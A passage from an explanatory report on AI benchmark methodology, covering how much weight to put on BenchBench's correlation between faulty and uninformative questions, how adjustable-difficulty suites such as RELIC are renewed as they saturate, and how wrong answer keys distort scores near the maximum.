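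In *BenchBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that models which wrote more faulty questions also wrote questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, with a correlation of −0.62. This is plausible, because a wrong answer key can penalise the best models. But the result is fragile. It comes from six models, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.4. Leaving out GPT-5 mini, which wrote the fewest faulty questions and the most informative ones, weakens the correlation to −0.15.

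Better evidence would come from comparing many models of similar general ability. If RELIC scores were better than MMLU-Pro scores at predicting which of them could write valid code in an unfamiliar programming language, RELIC would be measuring something useful that the general tests do not measure. A more direct test would be to train a model to parse new grammars and see whether it also becomes more accurate at writing such code.

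### Saturation and renewal

A suite is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Results also become outdated, even before a suite is saturated. For example, the journal version of Petty and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2026, more than a year after they tested OpenAI's models.

Suites with adjustable difficulty are the easiest to renew. RELIC's generator can make larger grammars, longer strings and harder invalid strings, and Petty and colleagues also suggest moving on to context-sensitive languages. Dong and colleagues have a generator for each of their tasks, with a parameter for the length or depth of the input. *MLRegTest* is a fixed collection, but scores on it can still improve. With the largest training sets, the best architecture averaged 93.9%, and no architecture has mastered all the classes. Released items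 from fixed collections may also end up in training data.

When a suite is made harder, new scores can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. To link the two versions, testers can run some of the same models on both, or keep some of the old difficulty settings in every new version and draw fresh items for them. They can also report the size of the largest grammar on which a model still gets, say, 75% of the answers right. This score has no fixed maximum, as long as the generator can always produce larger grammars than the best model can handle.

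Faulty items matter more when scores are near the maximum. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and one that scores 98% has matched some of the errors. So before making a suite harder, its designers should check the items that all the best models get wrong, since these are the most likely to have faults like the palindrome machine's.
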